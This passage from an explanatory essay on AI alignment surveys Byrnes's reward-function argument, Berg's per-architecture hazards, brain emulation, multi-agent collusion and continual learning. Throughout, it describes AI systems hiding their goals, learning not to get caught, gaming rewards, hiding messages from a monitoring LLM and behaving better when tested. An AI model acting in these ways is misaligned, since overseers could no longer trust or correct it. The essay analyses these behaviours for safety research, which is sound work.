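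You can usually take a person's kindness at face value, and Byrnes thinks the same is broadly true of an LLM that learned its behavior from people. But an RL agent that gains something by appearing kind would act kindly whether or not it cared about anyone.

### The empty slot in the source code

Byrnes imagines the source code of a brain-like AGI with a blank space marked "reward function". The programmers can write anything there, but he claims that nobody knows what to write to keep the finished system from trying to kill everyone.

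He set out this problem at length in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reply to the RL pioneers David Silver and Richard Sutton. Their paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predicts that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. A user might type "improve my fitness", and a neural network would turn this into a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The reward for "help me learn Spanish" might be the user's exam results. Users could also report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust the reward accordingly.

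Byrnes expects much the same kind of agent, but he thinks the plan for controlling it would fail, as he thinks LeCun's would. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise forever. An agent given five years to raise a Spanish exam mark could copy itself, earn or steal a fortune, and bribe whoever runs the exam. Silver suggested in a podcast that a system that responded to human distress would stop making paperclips once they began to upset people. Byrnes answers that it might get a higher score by changing people to show less distress. The plan would let software choose among many possible rewards, but Byrnes calls these a "100-dimensional snake pit" because he thinks each would be dangerous.

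These examples assume an agent that is already powerful enough to coerce its users. A weaker agent would get bad feedback for trying, and might learn to avoid coercion long before it could succeed. Byrnes answers that a reward based only on what an agent visibly does can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", and he expects a capable agent to learn not to get caught. Which lesson it learns may depend on how often it gets away with bad behavior during training, which nobody can know yet for a system like this.

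Programmers could instead train a second network to recognise good behaviour and use its score as the reward, as they do in RL from human feedback. Byrnes thinks this works for LLMs because training only has to slightly adjust abilities they already have. If the training is too strong, the LLM finds strange text that fools the scorer, such as the word "bean" repeated, and becomes less capable. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all of its behaviour from reward, so gentle training would leave it useless. Strong training would make it capable, but it might use its abilities to do whatever the scorer mistakenly rewarded.

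Even a well-chosen reward might not produce the intended motives, because the critic judges a plan before any reward arrives. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug that their brain would reward them for taking. Some people with alcohol problems go further and take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function. That is sensible for them, but a programmer would not want an AGI to do the same. Because a brain-like AGI keeps learning, reward would correct most of the critic's mistakes soon after the AGI acted on them. Byrnes worries about mistakes involving experiences the AGI deliberately avoids, or actions that nobody can undo, such as copying itself to another computer.

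RL researchers already get good results despite problems like these. When an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect points while its boat was on fire, they could switch it off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working, and to keep making money, until an agent can plan well enough to foresee that its programmers will switch it off. The agent would then have a reason to hide its goals. Agents might make clumsy attempts at deception before that point, but he thinks developers would fix each one and congratulate themselves. Kraus's hope that safety work will carry over from one generation to the next therefore depends on whether those fixes change an agent's goals or only what it lets people see.

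### Where does the skill come from?

A machine can't do something impressive by acting at random, so something must explain how it found the right actions. Byrnes thinks that for an LLM, 99 per cent of the explanation is that a person would have written something similar in the same situation. For a brain-like AGI, he thinks 99 per cent of the explanation is that the action was part of a plan the system wanted to carry out because of its present and past rewards.

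He illustrates the point about LLMs with some admittedly made-up chances that a model will produce a difficult mathematical proof. One can convert them into bits, where each bit is a doubling of the chance of success:

$$\text{bits}=\log_2\frac{\text{chance after training}}{\text{chance before training}}$$

| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | – |
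| After pre-training | 0.1% | about 156 |
| After RL from feedback | 1% | about 3 |
| After RL on verifiable rewards | 30% | about 5 |

Pre-training accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 per cent. This is slightly below 99 per cent, but Byrnes doesn't claim to be precise. He also cites several papers from 2025 that play down what RL on verifiable rewards adds. In his view, RL uses a lot of computing power to generate attempts but makes relatively few changes to the weights.

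The percentage depends heavily on the untrained network's assumed chance of success. If that chance were one in 10²⁰, pre-training would account for only about 87 per cent of the bits. Most of those bits also go on things like spelling and grammar, which proofs need but which hardly matter for safety. The two RL stages together raise the chance of success by a factor of 300, and rewards that strong could also make a rare form of cheating common. So even if Byrnes is right about where an LLM's skill comes from, the small share of bits from RL could do a lot of damage to its character.

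Byrnes seems to accept this. He sorts the behaviour of a newly pretrained model into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and behaviour that is incoherent or grumpy. Very little of it is treacherous at this stage, because people who write nicely on the internet are rarely plotting anything. RL from human feedback removes much of the bad behaviour that people can see, but the two nice kinds look alike, so their ratio stays about the same. RL on verifiable rewards favours whatever succeeds, and he expects this to increase the share of treacherous behaviour. He cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Better tests should reduce the problem, but he doesn't know whether they could remove it.

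### Two ways to lose the protection of imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), whose title uses the abbreviation for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes turned the question about skill into an argument about the future. He claims that only two explanations of great competence work in practice. Either a system imitates people who are already competent, or it is consequentialist. There are then two possibilities for LLMs:

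- **LLMs remain mainly imitators.** They never get far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence eventually comes from another design, which has to be consequentialist.
- **Somebody takes LLMs far beyond human knowledge.** The only way to do this is to make them thoroughly consequentialist.

Byrnes thinks the first is more likely, but he thinks superintelligence would be ruthless by default in either case. He uses "ruthless" to mean that the system would pursue even a harmless-sounding aim, such as "it's good if the human is happy", by doing whatever makes happiness most probable, including drugging the human by force. "By default" means that nobody has yet invented a technique to prevent this.

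Readers questioned whether there are only two explanations. One noted that people learn a great deal from random surprises, and that this is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a goal. Another suggested that a model could think for a long time, keep its best work and train on that. Byrnes replied that the model would also train on its mistakes, which would build up over many rounds. He argues more generally that if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it.

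That defence doesn't address the mixed system many optimists expect, which plans like a consequentialist but keeps the roughly human motives it learned by imitation. To rule this out, Byrnes needs a reason to think those motives would fade.

### The sealed box

He gives one in the comments on the same essay, where he imagines putting millions of LLMs in a sealed box with a virtual world to live in and opening it after the equivalent of thousands of years. Byrnes thinks LLMs as we know them could not make the kind of progress that people have made since 30,000 BC. People invented language and science and built a 100-trillion-dollar economy without anyone supplying them with training data.

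If someone modified language models so that they could develop new science on their own, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. A model that kept whatever seemed right would gradually drift into nonsense. Byrnes concludes that the process needs a test of success, which is in effect an objective. The model would also have to keep updating its weights, because centuries of new science wouldn't fit usefully into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. With every update, what it first learned from people would make up a smaller share of its training. If each round added as much material as the original text, that text would be half of the total after one round and 1 per cent after 99. Byrnes expects that the objective would eventually determine almost everything about the model.

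One reader put the chance that a good character would survive at more than 50 per cent. The reader argued that developers could keep training the character as the system learned, so that this training never shrank towards zero as a share of the total. The model could also judge new experiences by the values it already had, as people often do. Byrnes asked in reply where the training data for all those updates would come from, and said that many people who work on LLMs assume someone will solve this problem but don't think through how.

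This is a fair challenge, but the reader's idea seems at least as plausible as Byrnes's. A smaller share of the training data doesn't have to mean less influence on motives, since a person can spend forty years learning chemistry without becoming less kind. The danger is greater if the system itself has to decide what counts as good character, because small errors in that judgement could build up just as errors about science could. People outside the box could correct those errors, but the box would then no longer be sealed, and human supervisors might not understand science centuries ahead of their own.

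### Are people ruthless too?

Human brains are reinforcement learners of this kind, and most people plan and pursue goals without being ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and for this reason thinks a safe design probably exists. But people evolved social instincts, and he thinks programmers would have to find out how those instincts work and write something similar.

A reader answered that programmers might not have to understand the instincts, because evolution produced them without any understanding. People are good at spotting false friends, so natural selection favoured those who really cared. Developers could select AI systems the same way, with the advantage that they can watch everything a system does and run any number of tests on it. The reader added that keeping up a pretence takes a lot of mental effort.

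Byrnes thinks a pretence is easy to keep up. People can talk about a television character and then about the actor without getting confused, and he thinks lying tires them more emotionally than mentally. He also replies that evolution selected the brain's reward function, whereas AI developers normally write theirs and select only the behaviour it produces. Developers could in principle search for a good reward function too. Byrnes guesses that the part of the human one responsible for compassion and following norms would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but testing each candidate would mean raising a whole AGI and then finding out whether its kindness was real.

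Byrnes would rather see people design the reward function. The revised series adds this as a research programme and rates its priority four stars out of five, or five when the work is aimed closely at safety. RL researchers have spent far more effort on how to maximise rewards than on what the rewards should be, though they have a few ideas, such as rewarding curiosity or inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Byrnes thinks compassion will need an unusual kind of reward that depends on what the agent is thinking as well as what it does. He doesn't yet know how to write one, and isn't certain it would be enough, since becoming kind may also require a human body and a childhood among other people.

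A good upbringing would not make up for a bad reward function. Parents can shape how their children behave at home, but the children may drop those habits after living for years in a distant city. Byrnes expects an AGI that keeps learning to settle into whatever behavior its reward function favors in the real world, regardless of how its programmers raised it.

All this makes Byrnes more hopeful than Yudkowsky in some respects. Evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly, by building drives that shaped what people learned, but programmers will write the drives themselves. Byrnes also rejects the idea that a superintelligence must care only about future outcomes. He thinks an AGI with no preferences about the future would never achieve much, and companies with more ambitious machines would overtake it. But people also have other kinds of preference, such as wanting to be a good friend,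 and they still built a civilisation. Byrnes thinks that if an AGI could have a stable mixture too, its builders would have more than one safe target to aim at.

### Could imitation extend to learning itself?

One reader of the sealed-box argument objected that people in the box would invent things, so LLMs that did not would be bad imitations of people. A good enough imitator would copy how people learn as well as what they know. If this is possible, an imitator could go far beyond present knowledge, perhaps while keeping a human character, and the first branch of Byrnes's argument would fail.

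Byrnes answers this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Suppose a transformer is shown a deep Q network learning the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and have it imitate what it was shown. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would work out the Q network's learning rule and run it. A real transformer is limited to what a transformer with fixed weights can do, and Byrnes doubts that this includes millions of steps of another system's learning, each building on the last. The practical way to get the results is to run the learning algorithm itself, but the new skill would then come from that algorithm and not from imitation.

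Byrnes thinks an LLM can imitate "Joe today", and even Joe after a month of studying category theory, an area of mathematics, but not how Joe changes during that month. He doesn't think notes would be enough either. Suppose developers trained an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then gave it a textbook on the subject. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that went beyond the book. The ideas in linear algebra depend on one another, and the model has only a fixed number of layers to make sense of them before it writes its next word. A person's brain, by contrast, would change over the weeks she spent reading the book.

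One reader replied that a model can write down what it has worked out, so that its early layers have a better explanation to start from next time. RL could also teach it to write notes that suit it particularly well, the reader argued. Byrnes answered that the notes would be as unintelligible to the model as the textbook. Another reader found this convincing and suspected that fitting so much learning into a few layers would be very inefficient. The first reader also doubted that an AI would need to learn anything as deep as linear algebra to automate AI research.

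Byrnes leaves open the possibility that LLMs could reach superintelligence, since someone could give them a separate way to keep learning. He claims only that what they learned that way wouldn't come from imitation. The linear algebra experiment would be a good test of part of this claim, but in March 2026 he wrote that nobody had done it.

### What would count against him

RL plays a growing part in training LLMs, and one reader thought this should make Byrnes less confident that LLMs' abilities come mostly from imitation. Byrnes had already acknowledged in *Foom & Doom 2* that his rule of thumb might fail as RL grew, and said that people should then worry more about scheming. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* describes the RL in present LLMs as a "thin layer" of consequentialism. He distinguishes how much computing power goes into RL from how much influence it has.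 A developer could use more computing power for RL than for pre-training and still have a model that drew most of its behaviour from human text.

Another reader asked whether he would change his mind if RL came to dominate and the models still weren't psychopathic. Byrnes gave three examples of results that would confuse him, each with a different degree of confidence:

- He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pre-training altogether, used only RL on verifiable rewards, and got a system that wasn't psychopathic.
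- He would probably be confused if a company used so much RL that the model's chain of thought no longer resembled any language, and the model still wasn't psychopathic.
- He might be confused if RL began to produce results that the pretrained model had almost no chance of reaching, such as one in 10¹⁰⁰.

By the earlier calculation, RL would contribute about 330 bits in the last case, more than twice what pre-training contributes in his example. Byrnes noted that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, because he might find an explanation that fitted his view. He had also answered fairly quickly and thought he could make a firmer prediction with more time.

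If Byrnes is right that a capable schemer would look nice, people would find it hard to agree on whether such a system was psychopathic. The tests would therefore be most useful on systems too weak to fake good behaviour for long, which are the ones he worries about least. He also thinks that bad behaviour in present LLMs reveals little about brain-like AGI. In 2025, he attributed the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model to a minor training problem, which he expected companies to fix without new ideas. An agent that learned from reward alone and stayed kind when nobody could catch it would be much better evidence against him. Building even a small one would mean filling the empty slot with something that worked.

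## The view that each route brings hazards of its own

Byrnes warns about one design, but Cameron Berg, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a method that can be applied to any number of designs. He thinks some dangers, especially misalignment, could arise under any learning architecture. But engineers can learn very little about what to look for in their own design from a description general enough to fit them all. Berg therefore wants researchers to work out what each general danger would look like in each plausible design, how likely it is there, and what would prevent it.

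In his main example, someone asks an AI to raise living standards in poor countries. An aligned system introduces good economic policies because they make people in general better off. A system that makes a handful of people fantastically rich also raises average income, but in a way nobody wanted, and Berg calls this outer misalignment. Or a system might introduce exactly the right policies in order to win people's trust and take control later. He calls this inner misalignment, because the system does the right thing for the wrong reason. (Many researchers use "outer" for a badly chosen training objective and "inner" for a system that has learned some other goal.)

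Neither definition mentions a network or a learning method. Berg thinks a person giving an obedient AI a terrible goal is about as close as possible to a danger that doesn't depend on architecture, although the same goal might be riskier in one design than another.

### Three ways in which designs differ

Berg compares designs along three axes:

- **Learning method.** Berg contrasts RL with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. Imitation learning is one form of supervised learning.
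- **Familiarity.** People will find it harder to control a system whose learning algorithm they don't understand. Berg thinks a truly alien algorithm is most likely if AI systems design their own successors.
- **Learning after release.** Some systems stop learning before people use them, and others carry on.

He also expects every problem to get harder as intelligence rises. An octopus, for example, may escape from a glass tank that would hold most other sea creatures.

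Familiarity is the only one of the three that researchers can improve without changing the machine. But it may protect people less than it seems to because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, engineers understand the code that trains a network far better than they understand the network itself.

Berg tentatively suspects that supervised learning is more prone to outer misalignment than RL, because only the loss function limits how a supervised system fits its examples, whereas RL designers can specify in the reward which ways of reaching a goal are wrong. He suspects that RL is more prone to inner misalignment, because a system probably needs some explicit representation of what it values to hide its motives, and an RL system is more likely to have one.

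The known cases don't support the first half of this guess. The agent that turned over the red Lego brick and the one that put a bucket over its head were both RL agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which Shearer and colleagues trained to make money in a simulated market. It learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled the other traders about market conditions. Designers could have penalized manipulation, but only if they had anticipated it. Examples usually contain more information than a reward about how to do something, so a system that learned from the records of honest traders would have been much less likely to discover this trick. It would still have picked up any tricks in the records.

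The second half is more plausible because, as Byrnes argues, a reward based on visible behaviour doesn't distinguish good motives from well-hidden bad ones. But the hardest objection Cohen and Hutter faced concerned a planner hidden inside an imitator, so supervised learning may have this problem too. A few striking examples also don't show how often each kind of failure happens, since researchers often look for unintended strategies in small RL environments.

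### Copying a person

Whole brain emulation seems the safest route if it produces a real copy of a person, because the copy would have that person's goals, and very few people want to kill everyone. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. An LLM trained on somebody's diary is a simulation. If you asked it about a childhood event that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make up an answer, while an emulation would either remember the event or tell you that it didn't.

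Even a perfect copy would share a problem with Cohen and Hutter's imitators, because people could run it in huge numbers and at high speed. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives number and speed as the two reasons emulations might become very powerful. The volunteer may have been kind and sensible all her life, but she lived among people who could argue with her, outvote her or call the police. A million copies of her would share her blind spots and might agree with one another about nearly everything.

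The first emulations would probably be too expensive for this to happen quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo from 2026, estimates that running one at human speed would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips used for AI. Most of them would be needed to hold the state of the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, in memory. The memo expects 40 million of these chips to exist by the end of 2026. At 20,000 chips per emulation, that would be enough to run 2,000 emulations if the chips were used for nothing else, or 20 if emulations got 1 per cent of the chips' time. These numbers are rough, because much of the working is in appendices that the author, who wrote the memo with help from Claude, describes as less polished.

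*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Early emulation now looks unlikely. The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with human emulation coming later. If so, computing would be much more plentiful when the first emulation arrived, and emulations could multiply much faster.

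### Stealing a person

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the danger would depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They considered emulation comparatively safe if people who own computing time can keep control of it, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. They leaned towards openness, though they thought publishing the technology would make it safer if the computers running emulations were secure and perhaps more dangerous if they weren't.

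A thief who copies an LLM's weights gets a useful tool. One who copies an emulation gets a person, and can restart her as often as he likes. Say he wants her help with a crime, and any one attempt to persuade or threaten her has only a 1 per cent chance of working. He can make each attempt on a fresh copy that remembers nothing of the others. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

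$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 0.993$$

Good character is therefore much weaker protection in someone who can be reset. The same method works on an LLM that usually refuses harmful requests, but a thief who uses it on an emulation is also coercing a person, perhaps hundreds of times. One suggested defence is to run emulations only in encrypted form, so that a thief couldn't read or edit their state, but nobody knows whether this would work on anything as large as a brain.

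An emulation's owners might also wrong it in trying to align it, a possibility that the philosopher Saad (2025) considers. If an LLM behaves badly, its developers retrain it. Retraining an emulation would mean altering a person's motives, perhaps against her will, so the usual remedy for misalignment may not be acceptable.

### Copying most of a person

These hazards depend on an accurate copy, which researchers are a long way from making. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Scientists have mapped every connection in the brains of several adult fruit flies, but no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect each electrical spike. MIT's McGovern Institute reports an estimate that mapping the mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years.

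The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030 and a budget of around $100 billion for mapping a human brain.

A map of the brain's connections doesn't show how they change as a person learns. According to the memo, the most advanced model of a whole animal in 2026 was BAAIWorm, a simulated worm that can move but can't learn, because its synapse strengths are fixed. A human emulation with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. To last longer, it would need the right rules for updating its synapses over hours and days, and these rules seem to be delicate. Antidepressants change how people process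 emotion, and a small variation in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. By contrast, people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak.

The memo concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might be perfectly coherent but slowly become a different person, as someone might after years on a drug. This would be hard to catch, because friends could talk to the emulation for an hour and be sure it was the person they knew, but a month later its judgement or its sympathy for other people might have changed.

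*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how trying to fix such gaps could make things worse. If a feature of the brain proves too hard to measure, researchers might train a neural network to stand in for it. They would keep whatever made the emulation work better, and it is easier to find a replacement that works than one that works the way a human brain does. Each replacement would make the emulation more capable but a little less human. The result might match a person for 30 seconds, then diverge as its artificial parts learned differently from a brain. It could then develop unintended goals, a hazard that emulation was supposed to avoid.

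Nobody has built a human emulation, so the essay's account is a forecast, but the gaps in the data are real. The essay quotes the judgement of Zanichelli and colleagues that detailed recordings of activity in human brains will probably always be out of reach, for physical and ethical reasons. Whoever builds a human emulation will therefore have to infer a great deal.

### Helping someone else to build a brain-like AGI

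The essay's author worries most about partial progress, long before anyone finishes an emulation. He or she thinks solving nearly all of the problems would be great for humanity, but solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of them would be quite bad. Knowledge of the brain will come in pieces, and some, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns, could be useful in an AI without making it any more like a person. AI companies are good at finding such uses. A half-finished emulation project might therefore help somebody else build the brain-like AGI that Byrnes fears. The author mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist has spoken of discovering the brain's "core algorithm".

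Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg, both long-standing proponents of emulation, discussed this problem and concluded that emulation research may not help AI much. It suggests that one might copy a brain without understanding its algorithms, as one can copy a book in a language one can't read. Eckersley and Sandberg had already suggested, less confidently than their other conclusions, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them.

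The essay replies that nobody could succeed by copying alone. Researchers would have to test partial models along the way, and any tool that could copy a whole brain could copy a useful piece of one. The essay admits that it gives little argument for the claim that pure copying would fail, and allows that mapping the brain's wiring may be helpful overall. It also concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, which it attributes to neuroscience's own limited progress.

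The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. This is an average for a small sum in a small field, and doesn't rule out a lucky discovery. It suggests that the danger lies mostly with a project that is close to success, or with one, like Flourish, that is deliberately looking for the algorithm. The memo also calls the case for emulations as a safety measure "weak", and argues that they would probably never compete with AI built for the job.

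### Agents that are harmless one at a time

A group of AI systems can cause harm that nobody would predict from testing its members separately. One example is collusion, which Hammond and colleagues define as cooperation between systems where people don't want it. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using programs that adjust prices based on factors such as the weather and competitors' prices. Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors, and by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition.

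The programs didn't have to exchange messages to do this. Imagine two stations that each earn 5 a day while both keep prices high. If one undercuts the other, it earns 9 that day, but its rival responds and both earn 3 a day from then on. With γ again as the discount rate, keeping prices high pays at least as well when

$$\frac{5}{1-\gamma}\;\ge\;9+\frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which is true whenever γ is at least 2/3. Programs that can check and change prices every few minutes make this easier, because a cheat has only minutes to profit before the other station responds. A program that cared only about the current sale would always undercut. The hazard therefore depends on foresight, or on learning that has the same effect, and not on the kind of network. The German figures show higher margins and can't show directly what the programs had learned, but Hammond and colleagues consider them strong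 evidence of collusion.

Collusion could also defeat some safety measures, since developers often have one AI check another's work. In an experiment by Motwani and colleagues, one LLM tried to send another a hidden message inside ordinary text while an equally capable LLM watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 18 per cent. The researchers had told the models to try this, so the result doesn't show that they were inclined to do it.

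Errors can also build up as they pass from one system to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in styles such as one for teenagers, and checked after each rewrite whether it could still answer factual questions about the original. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent at the start to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite kept about 94 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which might look acceptable in a test of a single rewrite. A better model would lose less each time, but people could also build longer chains. Even if each step kept 99.5 per cent of the correct answers, a hundred steps would lose about 40 per cent of them.

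Malicious instructions can spread faster than mistakes. Gu and colleagues showed that one doctored image could compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents, with each agent passing it on in ordinary conversation. The number of rounds needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of infected agents doubled every round, for example, it would reach a million in 20 rounds.

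Using several agents to check each other helps less if they all run on the same model. If three checkers each miss one error in ten, all three will miss the same error one time in a thousand if they are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies with identical weaknesses. This hazard depends on how people build AI, because training a leading model costs so much that many agents share a few underlying models. A wider variety of designs would lead to fewer failures of this kind but require more kinds of test.

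### General ability that belongs to nobody

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, warn that AGI might first appear as a network of limited agents, much like the arrangement Drexler described. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Their example is a financial report that no single agent could produce. One agent divides up the job, another finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. If groups like this could cover enough kinds of work, the network would have general intelligence although none of its members did.

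Developers can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of agents has no developer or release date, so people might not notice when one emerges. Its abilities might grow gradually as more agents joined, or jump when someone introduced a better program for dividing up the work. People might also be part of it, doing narrow jobs for a network that set its own objectives. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters that stay in unusually close contact.

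Hammond and colleagues compare the goals of such a network to those of a termite colony. It makes little sense to say that one termite wants a mound, but supposing that the colony wants one helps predict much of what it does. They also point out that combining an actor that can't plan ahead with a critic that can't act produces an RL agent that can do both. In February 2025 they called this part of their subject speculative and knew of no risky case involving the advanced AI agents of that time. The hazard of combined abilities is less speculative. Someone could link separate programs for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals, and get a system that designs dangerous compounds.

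Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that a patchwork might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because messages and payments between agents are easier to inspect than the numbers inside a network. They propose a controlled market where agents have verified owners, leave deposits that they lose if they cause harm, and face automatic pauses when activity rises too quickly, as on a stock exchange. This would help only if most agents used the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that careful agents could lose business to careless ones, since safety checks take time and money. Agents that can hide messages in ordinary text would also be harder to inspect than the proposal assumes.

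The hypothesis was easier to believe when single agents were weaker. Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person longer than about three hours, but the leading models have since gone well beyond that. One model may therefore become general before any network does. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues that a network would need its own safeguards even then, because the AGI would be dealing with weaker agents and with people. Checking that each agent is safe on its own doesn't establish that the whole network is safe.

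### Systems that outgrow their tests

Developers can test a finished model because it no longer changes. Berg describes the safety problem for such a model as making one known state safe. If the system keeps learning, developers have to consider all the states it might reach, ideally before release. He compares this to raising a child.

In symbols, with θ again for the weights, each new experience x changes the system by some learning rule g:

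$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,g(\theta_t,x_t)$$

Testers at release examine the initial parameters, θ₀, but a year later users are dealing with a system whose parameters have changed a great deal. The system's own behaviour also affects what it experiences next. An assistant that becomes slightly more flattering may attract users who enjoy flattery, and their approval then teaches it to flatter more. Testers could not have predicted this by examining the assistant alone.

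Slow changes are especially easy to miss. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks at release, and each week of learning raises that rate by a tenth. After a year the rate is about 1.4 per cent, 142 times the original. To detect a single week's change with reasonable confidence, testers would need to run about eight million tasks on each version. Comparing the year-old system with the released one would take far fewer, since 1,000 tasks would turn up about 14 failures instead of the 0.1 expected at the original rate. But this works only for dangers the testers thought to test for, and only if the system doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

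If thousands of copies of a tested system each learn from their own users, they soon become different systems that nobody has tested. If the copies instead pool what they learn, a bad lesson from one user can reach them all. Hammond and colleagues note that agents that learn from one another could secretly poison each other's training data.

Fixed weights don't remove the hazard entirely, because an LLM agent can also change through what it stores. Ju and colleagues altered one agent in a group chat so that it treated false information as true. The information spread to the other agents and persisted because agents could save it and look it up later. Developers can at least read or delete a stored note, which is easier than finding one bad lesson among billions of weights.

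Companies still have good reasons to want systems that keep learning. A fixed system repeats the same mistake until its developers release a new version, while one that learns can correct itself. Hammond and colleagues expect systems that adapt in use to have a competitive advantage. The German petrol programs already adapted in use, and an inspector who examined one on the day it was installed might have found nothing wrong with it.

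Some remedies are fairly simple. Tomašev and colleagues want periodic renewal of agents' safety certificates, and automatic limits when a system's abilities suddenly jump. Gilbert and colleagues have proposed "reward reports", documents that developers would keep up to date for systems that go on learning. A certificate would still describe only the system as it was when inspected, so how long it stays useful depends on how fast the system learns. A brain-like AGI that could master a new field in a week might need almost continuous testing.

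### Which hazards are shared

The table compares single systems of each kind with a group of systems, whose members could be of any kind. Brain-like AGI would belong in the column for agents that keep learning.

| Hazard | LLM with fixed weights | Agent that keeps learning from reward | Brain emulation | Group of agents | Shared or particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone to do serious harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, willingly or under coercion | Yes | Shared by all |
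| A thief can copy it and run it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, one member at a time | Shared by all |
| Pursues something nobody intended | Yes, through imitation or reward | Yes, mainly through reward | Yes, if the copy is inaccurate or trained parts fill gaps | Yes, possibly even if each member is aligned | Shared, with different causes |
| Differs from the system that people tested | Only through stored notes or further training | Yes, all the time | Yes, if it can learn | Yes, as members join, leave or adapt | Shared, but worst with continued learning |
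| Research towards it helps others to build brain-like AGI | Little | Yes, if the design follows the brain | Yes | Little | Shared by the routes that study the brain |
| Has the flaws of one particular person | No | No | Yes | Only through a member that is an emulation | Emulation only |
| Theft or retraining wrongs the person copied | No | No | Yes | Only through a member that is an emulation | Emulation only |
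| Members collude | No | No | Not when alone | Yes | Groups only |
| Errors or malicious instructions spread between members | No | No | Not when alone | Yes | Groups only |
| General ability appears that no member has | No | No | No | Yes | Groups only |

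## The view that some designs would be safe

If a hazard comes with a particular design, a developer can avoid it by building something else. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, which would make different steps of the risk argument fail. Eric Drexler would replace a single agent with many small services, and Yoshua Bengio would build a system that predicts and never acts. David Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof of safety, and Yann LeCun would write safety limits into a planner's objectives.

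### Many small jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how companies produce AI. Research and development consists of many tasks, which software can take over one by one. Some of these tasks are involved in building AI, so automating them could make the technology improve faster and faster without any program rewriting itself. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services. If a customer had a new kind of problem, a service that develops other services would build one to solve it, so the customer wouldn't take the problem to one general mind. At the EA Global conference (2018), he said that agents are useful products in this picture but not central to it.

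*Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Suppose a translation service has ten seconds to return a page, and its developers judge it only on that page. It may contain a lot of knowledge about the world, since this helps with translation, but still running tomorrow would not improve its result. The design therefore removes step 4 of the risk argument, in which systems seek survival and resources. Drexler even uses the orthogonality thesis to support this view, since it implies that a highly intelligent system can have a small goal that is soon finished.

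Advice is harder to make safe, because an adviser might get better results by manipulating the client. Drexler's solution is for the system to score each plan by how well things would go if the client carried it out, rather than score each message by how well things would go if the client read it. Misleading the client can raise a message's score but not a plan's. He concedes that competition may still favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

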